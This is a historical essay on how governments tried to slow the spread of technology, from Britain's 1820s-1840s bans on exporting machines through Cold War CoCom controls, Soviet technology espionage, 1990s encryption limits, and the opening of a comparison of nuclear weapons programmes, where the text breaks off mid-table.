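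### The argument over repeal, 1824 to 1826

The case against the emigration ban rested partly on fairness. Hume pointed out that a gentleman could take his whole fortune to France and spend it there, while a poor man could not take his skill, which was his only wealth, to the best market. The economist J. R. McCulloch added that the controls did not work and were hardly necessary, since low wages abroad, strange customs and a foreign language would keep most workers at home. The committee of 1824 also found that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the laws, and that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop a determined man from leaving, even under a new law. Parliament repealed the ban that June.

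Manufacturers who used machines, however, wanted to keep them from competitors. In June 1825 the people of Nottingham, the centre of the lace and hosiery trades, petitioned against free export. They warned that if their machines went abroad, they would have to "become citizens of the world" and follow them (Hansard). The Manchester Chamber of Commerce made the same prediction. But Hume told the Commons in May 1826 that Britain, by withholding machines, forced other states to make their own, and that foreigners were already offering strong inducements to English machine-makers. He thought it would be wiser "to send the machines abroad, and to keep the workmen at home" (Hansard).

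Both predictions concerned the same people, so the question was whether being allowed to export machines would make machine-makers more or less likely to leave Britain. Hume's prediction was more plausible, because a machine-maker with foreign orders and no legal way to fill them had an obvious reason to move. Textile manufacturers might also have moved if foreign mills had acquired their equipment, but only if they had lost their other advantages, which Hume said included cheap coal and iron, canals and large capital.

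Edward Littleton, who represented a manufacturing county, defended the ban more carefully. He accepted that copies of British machines would reach other countries in time. But those that had arrived so far were imperfect and needed British workmen to repair them, and he thought foreigners would take a long time to catch up unless Parliament opened the trade. He wanted to delay foreign competitors rather than shut them out for good, so his argument holds even if smuggling was common. It does depend on how long the ban delayed them, and nobody in the debate estimated this.

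The two sides also disagreed about how much was left to protect. In December 1826 Henry Warburton claimed that nine-tenths of British machinery was already open to all Europe and that anyone could copy models from an encyclopaedia. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, answered that inventors had made many improvements since the encyclopaedia appeared in 1821. Warburton called out that in that case they were secrets, and Peel asked why the country should not profit from them as long as it could (Hansard). Peel's reply has some force, since a country that keeps improving its machines can stay ahead even if every old design leaks. But it would still need to know that the ban made new machines take longer to copy than they otherwise would.

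Huskisson could see no reason to let mechanics leave freely yet ban machine exports, but he would not override alarmed manufacturers, least of all in the slump of 1826. Jeremy explains the apparent contradiction by how machines were built. Around Manchester the work was so divided that a spinning machine might need a spindle maker, a roller maker, a turner, a founder, a tinman and a maker of flyers (the part that twists the thread). A few emigrants could not reproduce all those trades, so manufacturers there could tolerate their departure. But they feared the export of a complete machine because a foreign workshop could take it apart and copy it.

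### Licences and the price of smuggling

The compromise gave the Board of Trade power to license exports. Huskisson's rule was to allow bulky machines that contained a lot of raw material and to refuse modern ones whose value lay in their ingenuity. Between 1825 and 1843 the Board received 2,098 applications and refused about 10%, according to Bensimon, who takes the figures from Jeremy. It usually approved machines for places that posed no threat, such as Egypt or New Zealand, and looked harder at those for Europe and the United States. The low refusal rate understates how strict the system was, because a maker who expected a refusal had no reason to apply.

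Some exporters were willing to evade the ban. Mark Philips, a Manchester MP, gave two examples in February 1841, when he asked the Commons for a new inquiry. When the Board of Trade told one applicant that it could not license his machine, he replied that the machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway, and that he had applied only to protect his reputation. Another man boasted of having exported 500 spiral cutters, which sheared the surface of woollen cloth, by declaring them as chaff cutters for farms.

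Hansard reports that he also quoted smugglers' charges from a pamphlet by a committee of machine-makers. The premium was 40 to 50% of the price for bulky machinery, 10 to 25% for small machinery, and 25% on average for all the machinery of a cotton mill. A foreign spinner who wanted mill machinery worth £10,000 in England would therefore have paid £12,500, so the ban acted like a £2,500 tax that went to the smugglers instead of the British government.

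Such a tax would have narrowed a mill-owner's margin but would seldom have determined whether he built the mill. Charles Hindley, an MP who feared free export, told the House that a cotton mill's yearly wages and profits came to about as much as its machinery had cost. By that estimate, the £10,000 mill would yield about £10,000 a year in wages and profits. If the machines lasted ten years, the premium would come to £250 a year before interest, or 2.5% of that sum.

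The premium also implies a rough upper limit on the share of machines that customs officers seized. A smuggler who bought machines at the English price and sold those that got through for 25% more would break even if officers seized one in five, since four sales at 125 bring in what five machines at 100 cost. Smugglers also had to pay for boats and bribes, risked a £200 fine and a year in prison, and wanted a profit, so the true rate must have been well below 20%. For small machines, at a 10% premium, the limit is about 9%. The machines that Huskisson's rule held back were mostly small, ingenious ones, which were the cheapest to smuggle.

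The figures come from people who wanted repeal, and it is hard to tell which way this biased them. Low premiums would suggest that the ban was futile, and high ones that it helped foreign machine-makers, and either argument would support repeal. Other evidence gives the figures some support. Charles Villiers, who also favoured repeal, mentioned a company at Cambrai that would deliver any English machine to the Continent for an extra 25%. Hindley used the same percentage to argue the opposite case, although both men may have read the pamphlet. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast who seconded the motion, put the premium much higher, at 50 to 75%. He also said that a new flax mill in Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, compared with £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. Part of the difference may be because the Ghent building had room for half as many spindles again. At a 75% premium the imaginary £10,000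 mill would cost £17,500, so for flax the ban may have been a serious obstacle.

Legal exports were also growing fast. Philips cited recorded machinery exports of £60,028 in 1831 and £387,096 in 1840, more than a sixfold rise, and exports to Europe rose thirteenfold. These totals exclude smuggled machinery. They also understate how much manufacturing capacity left the country, because "tools" had become a very large loophole. The word covered planing machines 20 to 30 feet long and lathes that finished in hours a beam that would have taken weeks by hand. Tennent compared the policy to giving a foreigner the tree and refusing him the fruit, since it allowed the export of tools for making machines while restricting the export of the machines themselves.

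He had seen the results on a visit to Germany. In Berlin, officials showed him rooms full of models and originals of English spinning machines, and assured him that every improvement arrived as soon as it appeared in Britain. A new machine works in Hamburg had an English director, English workmen, English tools and models, and even English coal. Some continental makers could by now undercut a smuggled English machine, which was the main complaint of the ban's critics. With a 25% premium on English machines, a Belgian maker whose costs were up to 25% higher could still win the order and gain the experience to lower those costs. The ban may well have sped up the spread of machine-making, as opposed to machine use, because it gave foreign makers a protected market in which to learn.

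The ban on exporting machines also encouraged inventors to send their know-how abroad. A British machine-maker could patent an invention in France but could not legally ship the machine there, so he had to set up a factory abroad or sell his rights to a foreigner. The buyer would expect drawings, full instructions and probably a smuggled model.

Tennent did not think these points settled the matter. If foreigners paid 50 to 75% extra for English machines, he reasoned, they must have needed them badly, and repeal would let them buy the machines at the English price. Belgian and Prussian makers might catch up anyway, but repeal would take away the advantage British spinners still had. The House committee still recommended repeal, and in 1843 Parliament passed a bill introduced by William Gladstone, by then president of the Board of Trade. Free-trade ideas had spread among the textile manufacturers,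 and Britain's technical lead had shrunk, so there was less to protect.

### Coal, skill and cost

Foreigners learned some British techniques within a few years and needed generations for others, although broadly similar laws covered them.

| Technique | Britain | An early example abroad | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Patent, 1770 | Philadelphia, 1775 | 5 |
| Bobbin-net lace machine | Patent, 1809 | Lille, by 1821 | At most 12 |
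| Water frame | Patent, 1769 | Rhode Island, 1790 | 21 |
| Puddling (refining iron with coal) | 1784 | Fourchambault, France, 1820 | 36 |
| Smelting iron with coke | 1709 | Upper Silesia, after 1788 | About 80 |

These are not always the first foreign cases, and the wars between Britain and France from 1793 to 1815 lengthened some of the gaps. But the longest gaps are for processes that depended on coal, and Harris spent much of his career explaining why. SHOT's *John R. Harris* (1998), an obituary by Eugene Ferguson for the Society for the History of Technology, summarises his answer. Techniques for heating glass or steel with coal were much harder to move than machines because they relied on the judgement of the workers who tended the fires. Their expertise consisted of "knacks", and Harris wrote that the essence of a knack "is its difficulty of communication". The French had spies and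 hired British workers throughout the century, but still struggled with these processes for decades. Harris thought that Britain's lead of about fifty years depended crucially on such workers.

Georges Dufaud, who managed the ironworks at Fourchambault in central France, toured the large Cyfarthfa works in South Wales in 1817 as a guest of its owners, the Crawshays. One of the Crawshays later saw what Dufaud was producing in France, told him, "You stole it from us", and married Dufaud's daughter the following year. Dufaud began recruiting British workers in 1820, when doing so was still a crime in Britain. He brought over about fifty, most importantly puddlers, who stirred molten iron in a furnace to refine it.

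Everyone at Fourchambault had the information they needed about the process. But Dufaud told a government inquiry in the late 1820s that his French puddlers cost him more than British ones despite their lower pay, because they burned much more fuel and wasted much more iron. The French had started at the age of 22 to 25, while the British had grown up with the work. He expected the children of his French workers to eventually match the British, which implies a delay of roughly a generation that spying could not have shortened.

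The economic historian Rainer Fremdling, in *Foreign Trade-Transfer-Adaptation* (2002), doubts that secrecy or a lack of skill was the main obstacle to the spread of British ironmaking. He argues that continental experts knew the British methods well and often had good reason not to use them. Wood was still plentiful in many regions, and visitors judged that wrought iron made with coal was worse than their own and no cheaper. Prussian officials knew of puddling by 1789–90 and chose not to introduce it, but they did want coke smelting for casting cannon and cylinders. Even in Britain, where no law prevented one English ironmaster from copying another, coke smelting spread little for forty years or more after Abraham Darby began to use it in 1709. This is the closest this history comes to a case without restrictions, and it suggests that much of the foreign delay would have happened without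 the bans.

Cost cannot explain the failure at Le Creusot, however, where the French did try. In 1776 William Wilkinson, the brother of a leading English ironmaster, took a contract to establish coke smelting and British casting methods there. The cannon the works made between 1788 and 1793 were too brittle, and the enterprise had failed well before it collapsed in 1814. Harris blamed the local raw materials. Fremdling objects that from 1836 the Schneider brothers built one of the most successful ironworks in France on the same materials, although furnace methods had improved by then. British law prevented neither Wilkinson's work in France nor the four months he spent advising the Prussians in 1788. In Upper Silesia, the Prussian state ironworks became the first on the Continent to smelt with coke continuously. The Prussians introduced the techniques step by step, which may have given their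 own people time to learn them.

The law probably made spinning machines more expensive and harder to obtain abroad, and it more likely delayed their spread by a few years than by decades. It could also have hindered the spread of coal-based ironmaking, which needed dozens of experienced workers on site. An exit ban is a greater obstacle to such a skill than to one that a single emigrant like Slater can carry, because each recruit becomes more expensive and the best may refuse to come. Dufaud's son complained from London in 1823 that Wales had the finest puddlers in the world but that the firm was getting "the scrap", at far more than Welsh wages. The ban was still in force then, but nobody has separated its share of that cost from the ordinary cost of persuading a Welsh ironworker to move to central France.

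## Official records of the Cold War embargo on technology

Britain's bans applied only in Britain, so once a Belgian workshop could build a spinning machine, Parliament could not stop it from selling to whoever wanted one. The United States had the same problem after 1945, because firms in Western Europe, and later in Japan, could supply much of what the Soviet Union wanted. It therefore pressed its allies to refuse the same goods to the same customers.

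### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their embargo through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which lasted from 1949 to 1994. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

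Officials from CoCom's member countries met in Paris to negotiate three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, caused most of the arguments. A French firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to Hungary, for example, applied first to its own government. If the French government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. France was responsible for enforcement, since CoCom had no inspectors or courts. Some members' laws covered goods but not drawings or data, so their firms could legally send a communist customer the plans for a machine they could not ship.

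Removing an item from the lists required unanimity, just as adding one did, so a single government could keep an item controlled long after the others had lost interest. Lind and Mastanduno give several reasons why the lists tended to grow. Almost any industrial strength can help an army, and when tension rose, as it did after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials wanted to weaken the whole Soviet "war economy". Presidents also used controls to punish Moscow for acts largely unrelated to technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. And officials risked more by decontrolling an item than by keeping it on the lists. Members of Congress were outraged when trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment, turned up in the units that had invaded Afghanistan. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers although,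 as *The Economist* remarked, "they could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

While the lists grew, the members also made more exceptions to them. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved, they made thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. The more exceptions Washington requested, the more the other members requested.

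### The Bucy report

In 1976 a Pentagon task force proposed a different approach in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. The report is usually called the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chip-maker Texas Instruments. Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. Most of their members came from industry, including Gordon Moore of Intel.

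All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than basic research or finished products. They called this know-how "the detail of how to do things". Firms learn it slowly and rarely give it away by accident, but they can teach it. The task force wanted officials to focus on three kinds of export: detailed instruction in design and production, products that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance information, and "keystone" equipment. A keystone machine is the one specialised machine needed to complete a production line of otherwise general-purpose equipment. For a buyer who already understands the process, it may be the only quick way to produce in volume, though buying it does not reveal the process.

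Each subcommittee then rated 17 channels by how effectively they passed on technology.

| Rating | Channels |
|---|---|
| High in every industry that rated it | Turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchange with continuing contact; training in high-technology areas |
| Medium or mixed | Processing equipment, with or without know-how; engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how; documented proposals; commercial visits |
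| Low in every industry | Licences without know-how; products sold without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

Transfer methods rank higher in the table when the seller teaches more actively. In an active relationship the buyer asks for specific information, applies it, runs into new problems and comes back with more questions, usually for several years. Collins had found something similar among laser builders two years earlier, though the task force drew on business experience. Engineering documents rank below training for the same reason that a circuit diagram was not enough to build a working laser.

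The task force wanted to preserve lead time rather than keep the technology from the Soviets forever. It assumed that a country with reasonable industry and research would advance at a certain pace alone, and faster if foreigners taught it. On this view, the counterfactual delay, D, is how much later a rival reaches a given level without teachers than it would with them. If both countries were gradually improving the same process, the gap would narrow anyway, and officials could approve a sale once the gap was small. If the United States had jumped to a new method, officials should refuse to sell anything essential to it, because few people would yet know the method and those who did would understand its value.

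The licensing office received more than 200 applications a day, about a tenth of them for communist countries. It gave equal weight to routine product sales and contracts that involved teaching, although the teaching contracts posed the greater risk. The Defense Science Board's task force wanted a drastically shorter CoCom list so that officials would have time for the few dangerous cases. It also distrusted "safeguards", under which the seller of a large computer kept staff on site and reported monthly on how the customer used it, because a seller who reported a violation would lose a customer.

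The ranking summarizes expert opinion, and the task force called it "obviously arbitrary". Nobody tested it against what recipients later built. The members also had something to gain, because freer product sales would help their firms, while tighter control of know-how would mostly restrain competitors who were willing to sell it. In three of the four industries, some companies had been selling know-how that their rivals considered proprietary. But the rankings from the four industries were very similar. The assumption that the Soviet Union had the skilled people and suppliers to make good use of teaching is more doubtful, and later research has questioned it.

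### Controls on data and on conversations

The task force also pointed to two ways know-how could reach communist countries without anything passing through customs. American citizens could work as consultants on factories there, and citizens of those countries could train at advanced laboratories in the United States. Export law already covered both if the technology was American, but the people involved might not know this, and the government might never find out about the consulting or training.

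Congress took up the general idea in 1979, when it told the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. Bucy's group had wanted a short list, but by 1982 it ran to about 700 pages, and some of the exporters it applied to could not read it because part of it was secret. Lind and Mastanduno think the focus on know-how itself widened the controls. An official can tell a military computer from a civilian one by its specification and its buyer, but the same skill is used to make both. The Bucy report even described ordinary commercial use of computers as a danger, because it gave Soviet staff experience with large, complex systems.

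Both main sets of American export rules came to require approval before anyone passed controlled technical data to a foreign national, in writing or in speech, unless an exemption applied. The Commerce Department gave its version, the deemed export rule, its modern form in 1994. Under this rule, a California company needs the same permission to show controlled technology to an Indian engineer on its staff as it would to send the technology to India, even if the engineer plans to stay in the United States. Explaining a process or letting someone inspect the equipment can be enough to require permission. Permanent residents are exempt, so the rule mainly affects students, visitors and employees with temporary visas.

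The rule fits the Bucy ranking well because it covers training and continuing contact, the channels the ranking puts at the top. But it can only control know-how that hasn't yet been taught. The task force had warned that releasing know-how is irreversible, and an engineer who learns a process under a licence still knows it after the licence expires.

### What the Farewell documents revealed

American officials long suspected that the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology systematically but could not prove it. Gus Weiss, a White House official who also sat on Bucy's task force, recalled a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The proof came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Soviet spies brought home. French intelligence code-named him Farewell. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, Vetrov photographed about 4,000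 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB unit that collected technology abroad.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense published many of the findings in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). This white paper does not name its source, but Lind and Mastanduno identify it as the Farewell documents. Soviet weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence, other agencies and allied services, of which East Germany's was one of the most successful. The requests could be very precise. One was for documents, dated 1974 or later, on three models of the IBM 370 computer.

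Between 1976 and 1980 the Soviet programme for collecting Western technology brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Soviet military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. Soviet designers estimated that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved them about five years and more than a thousand person-years of research. A second programme bought production equipment in bulk through dummy firms and smugglers. One West German trader, Richard Mueller, ran more than 75 companies in Europe and the United States. Over about ten years the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major machines for making chips.

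The files were internal, so nobody had written them to impress the West. But Soviet managers tended to exaggerate what an acquisition had saved, and the Pentagon released the figures while it was arguing for tighter controls. The success rates are also hard to compare. The white paper reports that the Soviets met about a third of all requests each year, fully or partly, while Weiss writes that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own. Both could be right if requests that weren't met one year stayed open and were met later.

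The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that stolen technology shortened some Soviet research projects by two to five years, but found that the basic time for fielding new weapons stayed about the same. The Soviets seem to have gained better weapons and lower costs instead.

The files also cast some doubt on the Bucy report's view that products are a poor source of technology. The 1985 white paper argued that protecting dual-use equipment was just as important as protecting know-how, because the Soviets copied samples and put imported machines directly into their factories. The disagreement is partly about how recent the manufacturing methods are. Bucy's group had doubted that anyone could learn *current* methods by taking a product apart, but a rival can benefit greatly from methods that are several years old. The white paper's example of a one-off purchase, an American tester for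 memory chips, is also close to what Bucy's group meant by keystone equipment.

At Weiss's suggestion, the CIA also used the Soviet shopping lists in Vetrov's documents to supply goods with hidden faults, including altered chips and flawed turbines. Weiss reasoned that the plan would work even if Moscow discovered it, since Soviet engineers would then distrust everything Line X delivered. He calls it a great success, but it was his own idea, and his account gives no figures for the damage. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, which Weiss says ended Line X's operations in Europe.

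### Milling machines from Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved willing sellers. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviets large computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied equipment to control them. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. Smoother, more precisely shaped blades make less noise, and by 1987 American analysts had found that Soviet submarines had become much harder to track.

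Toshiba at first refused to sell but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French firms were already supplying similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. The French government later replied that those machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". Each supplier was thus willing to hold back only if it believed the others were doing so too, and nobody at CoCom in Paris could check whether they were.

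The sale probably didn't account for the whole improvement. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, and the American spy John Walker had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Still, the case fits the idea of a keystone machine, because Soviet engineers knew the propeller shape they wanted but lacked a tool accurate enough to cut it.

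### Why the copier stayed behind

Soviet copies of Western electronics were often very close to the originals. The KR580IK80A processor was a modified version of Intel's 8080A, and its makers kept most of the American part number to avoid confusion. Soviet missiles and other weapons used copies of a family of Texas Instruments chips. The Soviet bloc's Ryad computers followed the design of IBM's mainframes and so could run software written for IBM machines.

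Even a perfect copy of a chip leaves the copier behind, because copying takes time. Suppose a new generation of chips appears every three years. A copier gets a sample one year after the launch and needs five more years to work out the design, equip a factory and produce chips that mostly work. It begins production six years after the launch, just as the leader releases a chip two generations newer. If it copies later chips in the same way, it will stay two generations behind, however good its spies and engineers are, until it shortens one of those steps or begins to design its own chips.

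The computers roughly follow this pattern. IBM announced its System/360 in 1964, and Ryad machines based on it began to appear around 1972. The System/370 came out in 1970, and its Ryad equivalents appeared in the late 1970s. The second round of copying left the Soviets about as far behind as the first.

Pentagon analysts expected the gap in chips to widen. As circuits became more complex, anyone copying a chip would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together, and master the processing steps used to make the chip. Only the connections are visible in the chip itself. If the extra complexity raised the copying time in the example from five years to eight, the lag would grow from six years to nine, or three generations.

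A finished chip also doesn't show which alternatives its designers rejected or why, so engineers who copy it get little practice in making the choices that the next design will require. The planning system made it hard to stop copying, because Soviet officials compared every major project with the best Western equivalent before they approved it, which favoured ideas already proved in the West. Copying could at best keep the Soviet lag from growing, though original designs might have lagged even further, given the state of Soviet factories.

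### Open science and the Corson panel

The US government's alarm about Soviet collection of American technology soon affected universities. A Congressional Research Service background pack (1982) lists the countermeasures the Reagan administration proposed, including a longer list of critical technologies and efforts to reduce Soviet access to American research. In August 1982 Pentagon officials warned speakers at an optical engineering conference in San Diego that their unclassified talks might break export rules or the terms of their contracts. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers, many at a few days' notice.

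The national academies of science, engineering and medicine had by then asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), accepted that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet military, but found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication were the source of "very little" of it. The panel worried most about the know-how a foreign visitor gains by working on an American research project for a long time, which again falls at the teaching end of Bucy's scale.

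The panel came largely from the scientific community, whose freedom was at stake, but the figures the Pentagon published three years later mostly support its findings. The Soviet agencies that collected openly, through academic exchanges and similar contacts, met about 20% of the fully satisfied requests and supplied only about 5% of what Moscow judged most significant. These shares understate the role of open science, since KGB and military intelligence officers also went to conferences, and the Soviets rated some of what they learned there very highly. Even so, the Soviets estimated that a whole group of conferences saved them roughly 100 person-years of work, a tenth or less of what they credited to the F-18 radar documents alone.

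Corson's panel recommended "security by accomplishment" over security by secrecy. A lead depends on how fast both sides move, and restrictions slow the leader too. Scientists work faster when they can read and criticise each other's results, and American laboratories relied on students from abroad. Secrecy would also work poorly because the Soviets had many other channels, some outside American control. The argument for openness is strongest where research quickly helps the leader make further progress. It is weaker for a finished military design, which few outsiders could have improved.

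The panel would restrict university research only if the technology met four conditions. It had to be developing rapidly and close to application, have a direct military use or involve production methods, give the Soviets a significant benefit soon, and be available only from the United States or from allies with equally tight controls. The government could then classify the work. In a few intermediate cases, it could bar certain foreign nationals from the project or ask for 60 days to comment on a paper before publication, but it could not order changes.

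In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which adopted much of this reasoning. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial design and production. Fundamental research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to use formal classification if national security required secrecy. Export rules now exempt fundamental research in a similar way. A foreign student can therefore learn in a university seminar how a new type of transistor works, while a chip company may need a licence to show the same student how to manufacture it.

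### The embargo or the Soviet system

Officials often expressed the effect of the embargo as a number of years by which the West led. Their estimates vary widely.

| Who made the estimate | Field | Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, head of export control at the Pentagon, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years, partly due to controls |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985, looking back to the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
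| The same, for 1985 | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| National Academy of Sciences committee, 1987 | Technology in general | 5–10 years |
| Roald Sagdeev, Gorbachev's science adviser, writing in 1994 | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years |

The Academy's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, and Sagdeev's from Weiss. The estimates may differ partly because some people compared laboratory samples and others compared mass production. Their motives also differed, since Pentagon officials who wanted stricter controls had reason to show a shrinking lead, while a reformer like Sagdeev had reason to stress how backward his country had become.

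These leads reflect every cause of Soviet backwardness, not just the embargo, so they don't measure how long the embargo delayed the Soviet Union. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon also calculated that without the controls the Soviet military would save between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more to match the gain. The second range is exactly 14.6 times the first at both ends, so it looks like the first estimate multiplied by an assumed ratio, not a separate piece of evidence.

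Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, judged that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno quote this with approval but think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. Managers had to meet production quotas, and a new process could disrupt output for months and bring little reward even if it worked. Suppliers in different industries had few direct links, so a factory that needed an unfamiliar part might have nowhere to get it.

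Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a Hoover Institution study, that even research designed to detect an effect of export controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of one. They also point out that Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the technology gap never closed. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because détente did not remove the controls on the most powerful computers. In 1974 President Nixon moderately raised the limit on what American firms could sell but still banned the largest machines and restricted the technology for making them. By the Pentagon's estimates, the gap in microelectronics narrowed between the mid-1970s and 1985, but that period includes years of both looser and tighter controls, so the narrowing cannot show which policy worked better.

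The chemical industry is a better comparison, because the Soviets bought much of its equipment openly. Hanson found that these imports led to continued dependence instead of a strong domestic industry. Managers at one plant made the British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell workers to use both hands and turn the valve three times counterclockwise. If factories gained so little from equipment that came with the seller's help, lifting the embargo would have done little for Soviet civilian industry in general.

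Unlike ordinary factories, the military had first claim on money, materials and talented engineers, and Lind and Mastanduno consider it reasonably capable of innovation. Evidence about ordinary factories is therefore less informative about weapons, CoCom's main target.

The two explanations also depend on each other. An embargo is most effective when the rival could use a product but cannot build it, and the Soviet Union's inability to build such products was partly the result of its own system's failings. Large computers seem to be the clearest case. Soviet scientists could have used them for weapons calculations and codebreaking, and Levin and colleagues, citing the historian Mario Daniels, note that experts on both sides recognised the gap in high-performance computing. Sagdeev considered the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer the most striking sign of his country's backwardness. According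 to Weiss, spies never obtained designs for one.

Such computers were also easier to control because they were bulky, expensive and rare, and often needed the maker's staff to keep them running. In late 1983 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of a shipment of seven large computers that Mueller had bought for the Soviets. Chips were small and plentiful, and as many as 100 million a year may have reached the Soviet bloc through trading companies. The embargo very likely delayed Soviet supercomputing, though nobody has established by how many years, and it did much less to keep out ordinary chips. Lind and Mastanduno expect similar controls to hold China back less than they did the Soviet Union, because Chinese firms are much better at absorbing and improving what they obtain.

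### Encryption in the 1990s

After CoCom closed in 1994, the United States kept trying to restrict encryption software, which required no factory to produce. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed strong encryption as a munition because it could hide foreign messages from the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1982 the Corson panel had already treated cryptography as a special case, in which researchers had voluntarily agreed to let the NSA review their papers before publication. But the central ideas of modern encryption had been in print since the late 1970s.

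Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so finding a 128-bit key, which American customers could already use, would have taken more than 10²³ years at the same speed. Any competent programmer abroad could write a program that used keys longer than the export limit.

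The government struggled to define what it was controlling. In 1994 the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier that contained the code for several ciphers, but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and a criminal investigation of Zimmermann ended in 1996 without charges. Supporters then published the code of a later version as a set of books, shipped them legally to Europe and scanned the pages back into a working program. A federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech, which put the controls at odds with the Constitution.

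The people who scanned those books could work without Zimmermann's help because a single copy of the text contained everything a computer required, whereas the Glasgow physicists had needed their Russian colleague with them. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that the export limits cost them sales without keeping anything secret, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits.

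While they lasted, the controls did delay strong encryption by several years for ordinary users abroad. Netscape, whose browser was among the most popular of the decade, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to most people abroad. Anyone who wanted something stronger, such as a security-conscious government or bank, could get it almost at once, but ordinary users generally kept what came with the browser.

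## Histories of nuclear weapons programmes compared

Unlike an encryption program, which works for anyone who copies it, a nuclear weapon takes factories, scarce materials and people from many trades. Even a complete set of documents gives a government only part of what it needs. Since 1945, governments that wanted the bomb have obtained different combinations of documents, experienced people and equipment. Comparing their programmes gives some idea of which mattered most.

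### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to a common assumption. They thought weapons design depends on skills that designers pass on in person. Physics textbooks would survive a long period of disarmament, but if nobody designed or built a weapon for about two generations, these skills would die with the last people who had them. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

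Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Physicists had worked out most of the basic physics by the time it opened in 1943. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, had written a year earlier that the theoretical problems might need three experienced men and about as many younger ones. The first plan for the whole laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, partly because the laboratory took on extra work and partly because practical problems that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

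MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, so they rely on judgement built up over years of working with experienced colleagues. Dennis adds that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such people at the height of the Cold War. Many designers had a motive to stress judgement, since they acquired it through nuclear tests and opposed a ban on testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was important, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the models.

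Other countries' nuclear weapons programmes offer a further test of whether documents were enough to copy the bomb. If they were, a country with good documents and the necessary materials should have copied it much faster than the Americans invented it. If skill mattered more, copying should have taken about as long as inventing, and the copy might have differed from the original.

### Documents without people, and people without documents

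The dates in this table come from MacKenzie and Spinardi, except for Libya's. They run from the start of each programme to its first test or, for South Africa, its first weapon.

| Programme | What it obtained from outside | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| United States | British research and scientists | 1942–45 (3 years) |
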